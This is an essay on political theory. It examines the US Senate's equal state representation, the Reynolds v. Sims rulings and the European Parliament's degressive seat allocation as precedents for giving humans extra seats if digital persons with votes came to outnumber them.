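# Degressive Proportionality and Malapportioned Chambers as Precedents for Over-Representing Humans

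## Equal votes and the problem of copied voters

Degressive proportionality is a rule for dividing a chamber's seats among units such as states or member countries. Larger units get at least as many seats as smaller ones, but fewer seats per person. The European Parliament follows a rule of this kind. The United States Senate goes further, since every state elects two senators whatever its population. Political scientists call a mismatch between units' shares of seats and their shares of population malapportionment, and both chambers have a good deal of it. Both are still widely accepted as parts of democratic systems.

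If some minds running on computers had a person's moral status and a claim to vote, these digital persons might come to outnumber humans many times over. With equal votes, they could then decide every election. One conceivable safeguard would give humans more seats than their numbers warrant, as small states have in some senates. No digital person votes today, and perhaps none ever will. But malapportioned chambers already exist, and people have long argued about their merits, so they are a better place to start than an invented constitution.

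### Why equal votes are the default

Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, calls for elections by "universal and equal suffrage". The slogan "one person, one vote" combines two demands: every adult member of the political community gets a vote, and no vote counts for more than another.

The usual argument for equal votes starts from equal standing. A law binds everyone who lives under it, including those who opposed it. If some of them had two votes each, the others could fairly ask why their interests or judgement mattered half as much, and it is hard to think of an answer they would have to accept. A more practical argument is that equal votes avoid a dispute over who should get more. One might want to give extra votes to the wise, or to the people with most at stake, but citizens disagree about who those people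 are, and somebody would have to set the weights before anyone could vote.

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only procedure that ignores who cast which ballot (anonymity), favours neither option in advance (neutrality) and responds to voters closely enough that one person's change of mind breaks a tie (positive responsiveness). Copied voters would make anonymity harder to justify, because a count that ignores who cast each ballot also ignores where the voter came from and how many others think exactly as she does. Among humans this does little harm, because nobody can produce new voters quickly.

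This makes equality the default, but not an absolute rule. Anyone who proposes unequal votes owes a reason for them, above all to the people whose votes would count for less.

### What copying changes

A human electorate grows slowly because a new voter takes nearly two decades to grow up, and she may not vote as her parents do. Digital minds would face no such delay, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and if the minds earned enough to pay for more hardware, their number could grow exponentially until some other limit stopped it. Population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. The copies would also start out as adults, so an operator who deleted one mind could immediately run a fully formed replacement. If a population of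 digital minds started with one and doubled every month, it would reach about 8.6 billion after 33 months, exceeding the number of humans. After three years, humans would be roughly a tenth of the combined population (own arithmetic).

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if digital minds made up an enormous supermajority of the population, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. One of their examples is a universal basic income, in which the state uses taxes to pay everyone a regular sum to make up for the unemployment that advanced AI causes among humans. Digital minds may need far less to live on than humans do. If they multiplied and had an equal claim to the money, an equal payment would have to fall below what keeps a human alive. A majority could vote for that payment out of a sincere attachment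 to equal treatment, without wishing humans ill.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a very tentative list of claims, holds that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. This worry differs from the two authors' 2020 claim, which depends only on numbers and would hold even if every digital person thought independently and voted as she pleased. The 2023 dilemma concerns manufactured votes. A party or a firm could win an election by paying for computers, so the result would depend on its budget.

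Giving humans extra seats is one way to modify one person, one vote. It would address the worry that digital minds could outnumber humans, but it would do much less about two rich owners who each made copies to outvote the other. That problem calls for remedies aimed at copying itself. A society could also combine responses, for example by limiting the creation of minds and weighting votes. Each response has drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom concede that limits on digital reproduction would infringe reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans. Such limits would also come too late if a digital majority already existed.

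The scenario assumes that some digital persons exist, that they have a claim to vote, and that they outnumber humans. The third assumption depends on how copies are counted. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. If it is another instance of the same person, copying adds no voters and the problem mostly disappears.

### Who would have a claim to vote

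Most democratic theorists defend one of two principles for deciding who belongs in an electorate. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects. The all-subjected principle includes everyone subject to the decision, which usually means subject to the law. Neither principle gives a definite answer about AI unless we also specify what sort of being counts.

The all-affected principle is too broad without such an addition. Even a simple program, a virus or a tree has goals in a thin sense, and regulation can affect whether it attains them. Defenders of the principle therefore need to restrict it to interests that deserve political concern for their own sake. They could plausibly restrict it to the interests of conscious beings. A stricter requirement, the capacity to form and pursue a plan of life, would imply that the interests of young children deserve no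 political concern, which seems wrong.

The difficulty for the all-subjected principle is deciding what it takes to be subject to law. On the weakest reading, legal personality is enough. Legislatures can grant that to almost anything, and some rivers have it. A stronger reading requires the ability to understand and comply with rules. The most demanding reading also requires the ability to recognise the law as legitimate, which takes moral judgement. Future AI may well be able to comply with rules, but it is uncertain whether it could ever exercise moral judgement in the relevant sense.

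Each of the two principles supplies a condition that the other lacks. A machine that could suffer but could not make political judgements would, like an animal, deserve concern but not a vote. If it could make those judgements but had no experiences, it could fill in a ballot, but the outcome would not matter to it. A good claim to vote therefore seems to require both consciousness and political agency, and the digital persons in the swamping scenario have both by stipulation.

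In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain whose mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult. She has no part in making the laws and economic rules that govern her circumstances. Rational agents with capacities like hers have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect them, so excluding her plausibly wrongs her. This argument is persuasive, but only against giving her no say. A digital person whose vote counted for a third as much as a human's would still have some say, and whether the lower weight wronged her would depend on the reason for it.

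Bostrom and Shulman allow that such reasons can exist. They give weight to two principles of non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came into existence. They add that equal moral status does not require the same treatment in every respect. For example, the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to remove the incentive for making them. This example ties the reduced power to an unlawful act, but a rule that favoured all humans over all digital persons would also reduce the vote of someone who was created lawfully and had no copies. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether a general privilege for humans would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy.

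No AI system currently votes anywhere. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against AI personhood in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). As of June 2026, Oklahoma's House had passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, and others were pending in Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington, Ohio and Missouri. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, and Missouri's *HB 1746* would exclude them from the definition of a person.

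### How likely the scenario is

The best evidence on the other two assumptions is a survey, and it is weak. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. It defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median participant gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The median probabilities for creation by a given date were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

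For the question about numbers, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system that arrived by 2040. They then estimated how soon the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of various numbers of humans. The median answers were two years for a million humans, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion. One reason participants gave for expecting such rapid growth was that training a system currently takes much more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first digital mind would have the hardware to run thousands or millions of copies fairly soon. Opinions varied widely. The mean for a billion humans was 89 years, even after Caviola and Saad excluded those who answered "never".

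These figures do not translate directly into numbers of voters, because one enormous mind could account for much of the total welfare capacity (the capacity to benefit or suffer harm) while having a single vote. Caviola and Saad also set no rule for telling one digital mind from another, because they found no suitable criterion. They warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important, since they recruited partly through research groups on the subject.

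The survey also gives some reason to doubt that digital persons would get the vote soon, whatever their moral claim to it. The median participant expected that ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would favour giving digital minds basic protection from harm, but only 30% would favour giving them civil rights such as self-ownership. Some participants thought that companies would train digital minds not to assert rights. A large population of digital minds without votes may therefore be more likely than a large digital electorate, and it would raise the problem of Emma's exclusion rather than swamping.

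### Measuring unequal representation

Nobody knows how large a digital electorate would be, so it helps to treat the human share as a variable. Let h be humans as a fraction of all persons with the right to vote, and let s be the fraction of seats that humans hold. The relative weight k is the number of seats per human divided by the number of seats per digital person:

k = (s/h) / ((1 − s)/(1 − h))

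If k is 1, humans and digital people have equal representation per head. If k is 3, a human has three times as much representation as a digital person.

The malapportionment index is the fraction of all seats in a chamber that would have to move from one unit to another to make the chamber proportional. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each unit's share of seats and its share of population. Halving the sum corrects for double counting, since every seat one unit gains is a seat another loses. With only two groups, the index equals the difference between s and h.

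Suppose humans are 10% of voters and hold 25% of seats. Their ratio of seat share to voter share, s/h, is 2.5. Digital persons are 90% of voters and hold 75% of seats, so their ratio is about 0.83. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives k = 3. Each group's seat share differs from its voter share by 15 percentage points, and the index is half the sum of these differences, or 15%.

The index can look moderate even when votes are very unequal, if the favoured group is small. If humans were 1% of voters and held 16% of seats, the index would again be 15%, but k would be nearly 19 (own arithmetic). Neither measure shows which group would win a vote. In the first example each human has three times the voting weight of a digital person, yet humans lose every vote on which the two groups divide, because digital persons hold three quarters of the seats. Humans would hold half the seats only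 if k equalled the number of digital persons per human, which is nine in that example.

### What a precedent can show

People who cite the Senate or the European Parliament in support of unequal votes may be making any of three claims. The first is that such an arrangement can work, meaning that candidates stand, the chamber passes laws, and the under-represented obey them. History can establish this, at least for the degree of inequality and the kind of population where it has worked. But the conditions that prevented conflict in those cases may be missing when some voters are digital. Californians who resent Wyoming's weight in the Senate can move to Wyoming, but digital people have no similar option because they cannot become human.

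They may instead mean that the arrangement is lawful because a constitution or treaty provides for it. This is easy to check, but the legal authority covers only that arrangement. The clause that gives every American state two senators does not entitle any other group to seats, and a legislature that wanted to give humans extra seats would need separate legal authority.

For digital persons, the most important claim is that the arrangement is just, so that those with less voting weight have no sound complaint. Long use and legality are not enough to prove this, since electorates that excluded women were workable and lawful for generations. Acceptance is also weak evidence when a rule is entrenched, meaning that the ordinary procedure cannot amend it, because people may put up with what they cannot change.

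Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing measures that would protect humans from a digital majority by asking whether we could endorse the same measures among non-digital minds in analogous circumstances. Humans have applied unequal representation to one another and argued about the result, so it can be tested against actual cases, whereas for most such measures one can only imagine the answer. The hard part is deciding which circumstances are analogous. If a small state deserves its extra seats because it joined a union on that condition, for example, humans could use the same argument only if they had made a comparable agreement with digital persons.

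## Equal representation of states in the United States Senate

Each of the fifty American states elects two senators, so every Senate seat is a base seat, one given equally to each unit before population is considered. The 435 seats in the House of Representatives are divided among the states roughly in proportion to population, with a minimum of one each. A bill must pass both chambers, so senators from small states can block legislation but cannot pass it alone. The Senate does act without the House on some matters, such as voting on the president's nominees to the Supreme Court.

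### The compromise of July 1787

When delegates met in Philadelphia in 1787 to draft a constitution, each state had one vote in the existing Congress. Delegates from small states wanted to keep that equality, while most from large states wanted seats allocated by population. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut proposed using one principle in each chamber. The National Park Service's *Friday, June 29, 1787* quotes a speech in which he argued that proportional seats in the first chamber would protect the large states against the small, and equal votes in the second would protect the small against the large.

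James Madison of Virginia, who opposed equal votes for the states, kept a detailed record of the debates. According to his notes for *Monday, July 2*, Ellsworth's motion for equal votes in the Senate failed on a tie of five states to five, with Georgia's delegates divided. A larger package containing the same rule passed two weeks later by five states to four, according to Madison's notes for *Monday, July 16*. Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland and North Carolina voted for it, Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia voted against it, and Massachusetts split two against two. New York's delegation was absent, as Gordon Lloyd points out in *The Three-Fifths Clause Revisited*. The package became known as the Connecticut Compromise.

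Each state had one vote at the Convention, which helped the small states win equal votes in the Senate. James Wilson of Pennsylvania complained that the delegates who favoured equality in an earlier vote had represented only a third of the people. Luther Martin of Maryland denied this, and added that he would rather see two confederacies than one without equal votes in the Senate. After the decisive vote, some delegates from large states considered proposing a separate constitution, but they could not agree on a plan. Jack Rakove, in *The Great Compromise*, finds "heavy-handed threats and poker-faced bluffs" in these debates alongside appeals to justice.

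The delegates also considered a milder option. Madison's notes for *Saturday, July 14* record a motion by Charles Pinckney of South Carolina for a second chamber of 36 members, with five for Virginia, four each for Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, and so on down to one each for Delaware and Rhode Island. This was close to what is now called degressive proportionality. *Senate Democracy* (Orts 2019) puts the population ratio between Virginia and Delaware at the founding at about nine to one or twelve to one, depending on whether enslaved people are counted. Using the higher figure, a Delawarean would have had 2.4 times a Virginian's representation under Pinckney's plan, compared with twelve times under equal votes (own arithmetic). Madison supported the motion as a reasonable compromise. It lost six states to four, after Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey said that the smaller states could never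 give up their equality.

Another motion from the same day resembles a proposal to over-represent humans more closely than the Senate does. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts feared that settlers in new western states would outnumber the people of the Atlantic states and drain their wealth. He proposed that the new states together never have more members in the first chamber than the existing states. This would have guaranteed the existing states at least half the seats, however many people lived elsewhere. The motion failed by five states to four, with Pennsylvania divided. Roger Sherman of Connecticut had objected that the delegates' own children and grandchildren were as likely to live in the new states as in the old ones. His reassurance would not apply to a digital majority unless humans came to see digital persons as their descendants.

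### Madison's objections and his later defence

Madison thought that states should have equal votes if the new government gave orders to states, but votes in proportion to their populations if it gave orders to individuals. He challenged his opponents to name a case in which the government would not act on individuals. Sherman replied that Congress would sometimes demand quotas from the states, though he wanted Congress to be able to enforce its own plans if the states failed to pay.

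Madison then listed five objections to equal votes. A minority of the people could block what the majority wanted, extort concessions by refusing to support measures that everyone needed, and impose its own measures through the Senate's special powers. Each new state would make the imbalance worse. Finally, equal votes would perpetuate the North's advantage over the South. This worried Madison, a Virginian, who believed that slavery, not size, marked the real division of interests among the states. His other four objections do not depend on that concern.

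The second objection came from experience. *Notes of Rufus King in the Federal Convention of 1787*, written by a Massachusetts delegate, records Madison's account of a man in the old Congress who held out against six states for three days, until they gratified "his caprice" to get his vote. Madison also warned that a minority of the people would fill the great offices. A veto therefore lets its holder demand something in return for consent, as well as keep things as they are.

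*The Federalist 62*, a February 1788 essay that scholars generally attribute to Madison, defended the Constitution to the voters of New York. It called equal representation "evidently the result of compromise" and said it was pointless to test it by theory. It argued that the small states would probably refuse a government more to the liking of the large ones, so the large states should accept "the lesser evil". This argument from necessity gives the people of large states a reason to ratify, but leaves open whether a founding bargain can justify unequal weights to later generations.

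Madison did offer some reasons of principle for giving states equal votes in the Senate. A republic that was partly one nation and partly a league of states might reasonably mix proportional and equal representation. Equal votes recognised the sovereignty that the states retained and helped them keep it. They also made it harder to pass bad laws, since each law would need the support of a majority of the people and then a majority of the states. But he conceded that this double check could sometimes do harm, and that special protection for small states would make more sense if they shared distinct interests that were in particular danger.

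Small states differ a good deal from one another. Vermont's senators usually vote against Wyoming's, though these are the two least populous states. Humans facing a digital majority would be more likely to share an interest, at least on questions such as transfer payments or the price of land, so they would have a better claim to protection on Madison's test than small states do. But they would also be more likely to use extra seats as a bloc, so digital persons would have more to fear from the arrangement than Californians have from the Senate.

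### How the rule became so hard to change

Amending the Constitution normally takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress, or a convention requested by two thirds of the state legislatures, followed by ratification in three quarters of the states. Article V, which sets out this procedure, ends with an exception that strongly entrenches equal representation: no state, without its consent, "shall be deprived of it's equal Suffrage in the Senate" (*Article 5*, University of Chicago Press).

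The exception was a late addition, whose adoption Robert Natelson, a retired law professor, recounts in the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* (2025). On 15 September 1787 Sherman worried that three quarters of the states might one day abolish a particular state or take away its equal vote. His first proposal, which would also have protected the states' internal regulations, lost by eight states to three. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania then offered the narrower clause about the Senate, and the delegates accepted it without debate. Madison attributed the motion to "the circulating murmurs of the small States".

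Natelson argues that Article V's equal suffrage clause forbids less than people often suppose. An amendment could give every state one senator, or ten, as long as the number stayed equal. It could even allocate senators by population if the states left with less than an equal share agreed. He leaves open whether a state's legislature could consent on its own, whether a state could later withdraw its consent, and whether an amendment could transfer the Senate's powers to another body or abolish the chamber.

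Reform would be very difficult even without the exception. Orts calculates that one third of the senators, representing less than 8% of the population, could block an amendment in Congress, and that thirteen state legislatures, representing less than 5%, could block it at ratification. The Senate's long survival is therefore weak evidence of whether Americans would choose it again.

### How unequal the Senate is

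In 2017, California had an estimated 39.5 million people and Wyoming had 579,000, according to Census Bureau figures tabulated by Orts. Each state elects two senators, so a resident of Wyoming had about 68 times as much representation in the Senate as a resident of California. The 26 smallest states, which elect a majority of the Senate, had 17.6% of the population of the fifty states. The four largest had a third of the people and 8% of the seats (own arithmetic). At the founding, according to Orts, senators from states with around 30% of the people could form a majority.

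The malapportionment index summarises the whole distribution as the share of seats that would have to move between states to make the chamber proportional. In 2017, 33 states each had less than a fiftieth of the population and were therefore over-represented. Together they had 29.6% of the people and 66% of the seats, so the index was about 36%, or 36 of the 100 seats (own arithmetic).

Orts cites the political scientist Arend Lijphart's finding that only Argentina has a chamber more unequally representative than the Senate. He also cites figures from the democratic theorist Robert Dahl that put the ratio in countries including Australia, Canada, Germany and India at no more than 21 to one. Federations can evidently give small units extra weight without going as far as the Senate does.

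The founders gave each state a fixed number of seats, and the largest population ratio between states grew with the country, from twelve to one to 68 to one over about 230 years. Orts cites projections that by 2040 two thirds of Americans will have only thirty senators, and that by 2100 the ratio will reach 154 to one. A fixed allocation would be much less stable if one side could copy itself. If the larger side doubled every month while the smaller side stayed constant, the ratio would rise from twelve to 68 in ten or eleven weeks (own arithmetic).

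### Who gains from it

The rule that every state gets two senators does not mention race or party, but it gives racial groups and parties unequal weight because their members are spread unevenly across the states. Orts quotes research which found that white people are the only racial or ethnic group that the Senate's apportionment advantages. When he wrote, about 61% of Americans were white, compared with 38% of people in California, 43% in Texas, 84% in Wyoming and 96% in Vermont. Orts calls the Senate a vehicle for entrenching white supremacy, but his figures show only that the rule has an unequal effect, not that anyone keeps it for that reason.

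John Griffin, whose 2006 article Orts cites, found that citizens with less weight in the Senate were also more likely to identify as Democrats and to hold liberal views on some issues, including spending on health care and environmental protection. In 2018, Democratic Senate candidates won 57% of the national vote, but the party lost two seats. Orts rightly warns against making too much of this result. Only a third of the seats were at stake, and Democrats were defending 26 of them while Republicans were defending nine. California's race was also between two Democrats, which inflated the party's vote total.

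Votes on judges are clearer evidence, because the House has no part in them. In 2017 the Senate confirmed Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court by 54 votes to 45, and the senators in favour represented 42% of the population. The next year it confirmed Brett Kavanaugh by 50 to 48, and the senators in favour represented 44%. Supreme Court justices serve for life and can strike down laws that both chambers have passed. Madison's fear that a minority would fill the great offices came true in at least these cases, but individual decisions do not measure how far the Senate has shifted national policy overall.

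A guarantee for humans would raise the same question of which powers to give the favoured chamber. If it could only reject bills, it could protect humans from hostile legislation, but they could not legislate alone. If it also chose judges or officials, a human minority could make decisions affecting everyone, and no second chamber could stop it.

### The best case for the Senate

Dahl regarded the Senate as a dramatic departure from democratic equality, though he put the likelihood of reducing its inequality at "virtually zero", as Orts notes in a 2018 working paper. A reply to Dahl has to explain why residents of small states should have more weight than other citizens, not merely why the states should exist. Sherman defended equal votes as a protection for state governments more than for small states. He thought the states could not survive unless they had representatives and a veto in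 the general government.

Wilson accepted that the states should survive but denied that this required equal votes. He said that large states were just as attached to their own existence and would defend it with whatever votes they had. King suggested that if the states needed a guardian, a third chamber could be created for that purpose, with equal votes for each state. He thought the second chamber, which would make laws for individuals, should be apportioned by population. These replies seem to answer Sherman's argument. A proportional Senate would still have represented the states as units, and Californians would have had as much reason as anyone to resist a national government that tried to abolish their state.

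The argument from a double majority is stronger. In a speech that the Quill Project reproduces, Sherman said that equal votes would put a majority of states as well as a majority of the people behind every public measure. A law with support in many places may be easier to enforce than one that a few populous regions impose on the rest. Ellsworth asked Wilson whether he had ever seen a good measure fail in the old Congress for lack of a majority of states, and said he knew of no case himself. But Wilson had already complained that the old Congress governed too little, and that equal votes would carry its weakness into the new government. The argument is more convincing to someone who worries more about bad laws passing than about good laws failing.

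A later argument is that unequal seats make up for unequal opportunities to organise. In 1948 the Supreme Court observed that people in concentrated populations have practical ways of exerting political weight that people in thinly populated areas lack. This argument does not depend on statehood, so it could in principle apply to other groups, but it needs evidence that the favoured group is at a disadvantage. It also supports only as much extra weight as the disadvantage warrants, and nobody has shown that living in Wyoming is enough of a disadvantage to justify a factor of 68.

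### Why states may not copy the Senate

American law does not let states imitate the Senate in their own legislatures, which suggests that the Senate is not a general precedent for unequal votes. Many states once imitated it in effect by electing one chamber from counties or districts with very different populations. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that both chambers of a state legislature must be apportioned by population. He relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection of the laws.

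Warren started from the principle that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres." He argued that no court would uphold a law that counted some citizens' votes two, five or ten times because of where they lived, and that giving unequal numbers of people the same number of representatives has an identical effect. This reasoning would apply equally to a constitution that gave humans extra seats instead of extra ballots. It also led Warren to reject minority control of a legislature, which he thought would deny majority rights far more than majority rule denied minority rights. He added that the Constitution amply protected minorities by other means.

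Alabama defended a plan for one state senator per county as a "little federal system". *The New Federal Analogy* (Berry, 2016) sets out the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting this comparison. The states were separate governments that had given up some of their powers to form a nation, whereas counties had never been sovereign and were created by the states to help carry out their work. The representation of states in Congress arose from unique historical circumstances, and the founders had not meant it as a model for state legislatures. These reasons explain why the Senate survives as an exception and limit that exception to units with a similar history, but they do not show that the Senate is fair to individual voters.

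Colorado's case, *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly*, which the Court decided on the same day, was harder. In 1962 the state's voters had approved, by 305,700 votes to 172,725, a plan that based the lower chamber on population but gave rural areas extra weight in the upper chamber. They rejected, by an even larger margin, a rival plan that based both chambers on population. The approved plan won a majority in every county, including those it under-represented. It was also mild compared with the United States Senate. The largest ratio between districts was about 3.6 to one, and counties with 33.2% of the people could elect a majority of the upper chamber.

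The U.S. Supreme Court struck the plan down anyway. It noted that the voters' choice had been less clear than it looked, because the rival plan would have kept an unpopular system in which each Denver voter had to choose eight senators and seventeen representatives. But the ruling did not depend on this, because the Court held that majority approval could not save a plan that violated the right to equal protection. On this view, the right to an equal vote belongs to each citizen, so others cannot give it up on her behalf. A referendum in which most digital persons accepted a lower voting weight would raise the same problem for those who voted no.

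The Court ruled on six states that day, by eight votes to one in four cases and six to three in the other two, according to the encyclopedia article *Reynolds v. Sims 377 U.S. 533 (1964)*. Justice Tom Clark agreed with the result in the Alabama case but thought that if one chamber followed population, the other might depart from it on a rational basis. The National Constitution Center reprints his opinion alongside the dissent of Justice John Marshall Harlan, who argued that the Equal Protection Clause was never meant to stop states from choosing their own democratic methods. He also predicted in *Reynolds v. Sims* that the legislatures of nearly all the other 44 states would fall under the same rule. In an earlier case he had called the Senate's existence "proof enough" that representation could take account of more than numbers.

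Justice Potter Stewart's dissent in the Colorado case is more useful here because it offers a test. He would have upheld a plan that was rational given the state's own character, as long as it did not systematically frustrate the will of a majority of voters. Modest extra representation for a group with distinctive needs might pass this test, but a permanent guarantee of half the seats for a small minority would be much less likely to, since that minority could block the majority whenever the two disagreed.

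A population ratio of 3.6 to one between districts is unlawful in Colorado's legislature, even with the voters' approval, but a ratio of 68 to one between states is lawful in the Senate because the Constitution provides for it. Someone who cites the Senate as a precedent for human seats has to explain why humans resemble the founding states rather than Colorado's rural counties.

### Orts's proposal and the objection from Article V

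Orts believes Congress could make the Senate more equal by ordinary statute. His "Rule of One Hundred" divides the national population by one hundred, which gave a unit of about 3.26 million people in 2017. Each state would get one senator per unit, with rounding and a minimum of one. California would have twelve senators, Texas nine, and Florida and New York six each. Twelve states would keep two, 26 would drop to one, and the chamber would grow to 110 members.

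Orts describes the result as degressive proportionality. A Wyoming resident's advantage over a Californian would fall from 68 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1. The widest gap, about 8 to 1, would be between Wyoming and Louisiana, because Louisiana has slightly too few people for a second seat. The malapportionment index would drop from 36% to 9% (own arithmetic). The plan would remove much of the inequality in a chamber of this kind while still representing small units.

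Orts bases his legal argument on the amendments that protect the right to vote, including the Fourteenth, Fifteenth and Nineteenth, each of which Congress can enforce by legislation. He argues that because these amendments came after the original text, a statute that carries them out should prevail over the rule of two senators per state. He adds that the Seventeenth Amendment already changed the meaning of "equal suffrage" by transferring the choice of senators from state legislatures to voters.

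The obvious objection is that Article V protects equal suffrage even against a constitutional amendment, so a statute can hardly change it. Orts's appeal to later amendments does not answer this objection. Under Article V, an amendment cannot deprive a state of equal suffrage without its consent, and Natelson notes that the Fifteenth Amendment took effect although six states had rejected it. If that amendment had authorised Congress to take senators away from those states, it would have done what Article V forbids. The Seventeenth Amendment does not help much either, because it changed who elects senators but left every state with two. The claim that equal citizenship is more important than a promise made to states in 1787 is an argument for changing the law rather than an interpretation of it.

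The statute would also have to pass the Senate. Orts considers his plan politically balanced and thinks it might attract support from both parties. But the 26 states that would each lose a senator currently elect 52 of the 100 members. Even if a simple majority were enough and every other senator supported the bill, at least two senators would have to vote to reduce their own state's representation (own arithmetic).

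## Degressive seat allocation in the European Parliament

Orts's plan would make the Senate more like the European Parliament. The Parliament passes most European Union laws jointly with the Council, where ministers represent the governments of the 27 member states. Citizens directly elect the Parliament's members, whom the treaty calls representatives of the Union's citizens. The Parliament is therefore closer in purpose to the House of Representatives than to the Senate. This makes its unequal representation harder to explain than the Senate's, although the inequality is much smaller.

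### What the treaty requires

Article 14(2) of the Treaty on European Union limits the Parliament to 750 members plus its President. Each state must have at least six seats and at most 96, and representation must be "degressively proportional". The European Council, which consists mainly of the states' heads of government, sets the numbers within these limits. It must act unanimously, on a proposal from the Parliament and with the Parliament's consent.

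The treaty does not define degressive proportionality. The European Council adopted a definition in 2013, and a resolution of the European Parliament (2023) restates it. Take two member states, A and B, where A has more people, and write p for population and s for seats. The definition comes down to two conditions:

- Seats do not fall as population rises: s(A) ≥ s(B).
- People per seat rise with population, before any rounding to whole seats: p(A)/s(A) > p(B)/s(B).

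Strict proportionality breaks the condition on people per seat, because every seat would represent the same number of people. The Senate satisfies both conditions. The definition therefore allows the relative weight k of people in the smaller state to be anything above 1, up to the ratio between the two populations. Germany has about 160 times as many people as Malta, so the definition alone would allow a Maltese resident up to 160 times the weight of a German resident (own arithmetic). The resolution adds that seats should reflect population "as closely as possible", but it gives no number.

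Because each member state must have between six and 96 seats, Germany can have at most 16 times as many seats as Malta. A Maltese citizen must therefore have at least about ten times a German's representation, whatever formula the Union adopts (own arithmetic).

People per seat is tested before rounding because states can only gain whole seats. Going from 21 seats to 22 is an increase of nearly 5%, so a state with 22 seats has fewer people per seat than a state with 21 unless its population is also nearly 5% larger. In *Power Compromise*, Pukelsheim and Grimmett (2024) propose a formula that entitles Sweden to 21.1 seats and Portugal to 20.96. Sweden has 1% more people, and before rounding it has slightly more people per seat, as the rule requires. Rounding up gives Sweden 22 seats and Portugal 21, which leaves Sweden with fewer people per seat, 479,339 against Portugal's 497,143 (own arithmetic).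 If the condition applied to whole seats, Sweden could not have more seats than Portugal, and many other states of similar size would have to tie.

### The 720 seats of 2024 to 2029

The Parliament has 720 members in the current term. The table shows how many seats thirteen states have and how many two proposed formulas would give them. The populations are the ones the Council used for its votes in 2023, which Pukelsheim and Grimmett also use. The people-per-seat figures are this report's own calculations.

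| State | Population | Current seats | People per seat | Cambridge Compromise | Power Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83,203,320 | 96 | 866,701 | 96 | 96 |
| France | 67,842,582 | 81 | 837,563 | 95 | 82 |
| Italy | 59,607,184 | 76 | 784,305 | 85 | 74 |
| Spain | 47,432,805 | 61 | 777,587 | 68 | 62 |
| Poland | 37,654,247 | 53 | 710,457 | 55 | 52 |
| Romania | 19,038,098 | 33 | 576,912 | 31 | 32 |
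| Sweden | 10,545,457 | 21 | 502,165 | 19 | 22 |
| Portugal | 10,440,000 | 21 | 497,143 | 19 | 21 |
| Austria | 8,967,500 | 20 | 448,375 | 17 | 19 |
| Ireland | 5,060,004 | 14 | 361,429 | 12 | 14 |
| Lithuania | 2,805,998 | 11 | 255,091 | 9 | 10 |
| Estonia | 1,331,796 | 7 | 190,257 | 7 | 8 |
| Malta | 520,971 | 6 | 86,829 | 6 | 6 |

A person in Malta has 9.98 times the representation of a person in Germany. Germany already has the maximum number of seats and Malta the minimum, so the treaty doesn't allow a smaller gap between them. The largest ratios all involve very small states. A person in Sweden has only 1.7 times the representation of a person in Germany, and the three states with six seats each (Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta) together hold 2.5% of the seats.

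The European Parliament's seat allocation rule weakens the large states' majority without giving control to a small minority of citizens. Its malapportionment index is about 15%, compared with 36% for the US Senate. The five largest member states have 66% of the Union's people and 367 seats, six more than a majority. If every member from the other 22 states voted together, they would still be eight votes short of a majority (own arithmetic). In the US Senate, states with less than a fifth of the people can form a majority.

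This allocation came from bargaining. When the United Kingdom left the Union in 2020, the other states shared out 27 of its 73 seats and kept 46 in reserve (Subotić and Dimitrov 2026, *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament*). In June 2023 the Parliament proposed to enlarge itself from 705 members to 716. It rejected amendments from French members that would have given France 83 seats and Belgium 22 (Agence Europe, *European Parliament recommends a 716 seat chamber for 2024 2029 legislature*). Six weeks later the European Council produced a draft decision that gave France 81 seats instead of 79 and added one each for Belgium and Poland (European Parliament 2023). One of the Parliament's rapporteurs complained that nobody had consulted the Parliament about these four seats, according to IEU Monitoring. All the added seats came from the reserve, so no state lost any.

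The Parliament concedes in its resolution that past allocations resulted from "political negotiations" and do not automatically comply with degressive proportionality. Whether the present allocation complies depends on the population figures used. On those in the table, people per seat rise with population across all 27 states (own arithmetic). Müller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, uses newer figures from Eurostat, the Union's statistical office. On these, there are four cases in which a smaller state has more people per seat than a larger one: Spain has more than Italy, the Netherlands more than Romania, Denmark more than Bulgaria, and Ireland more than Slovakia.

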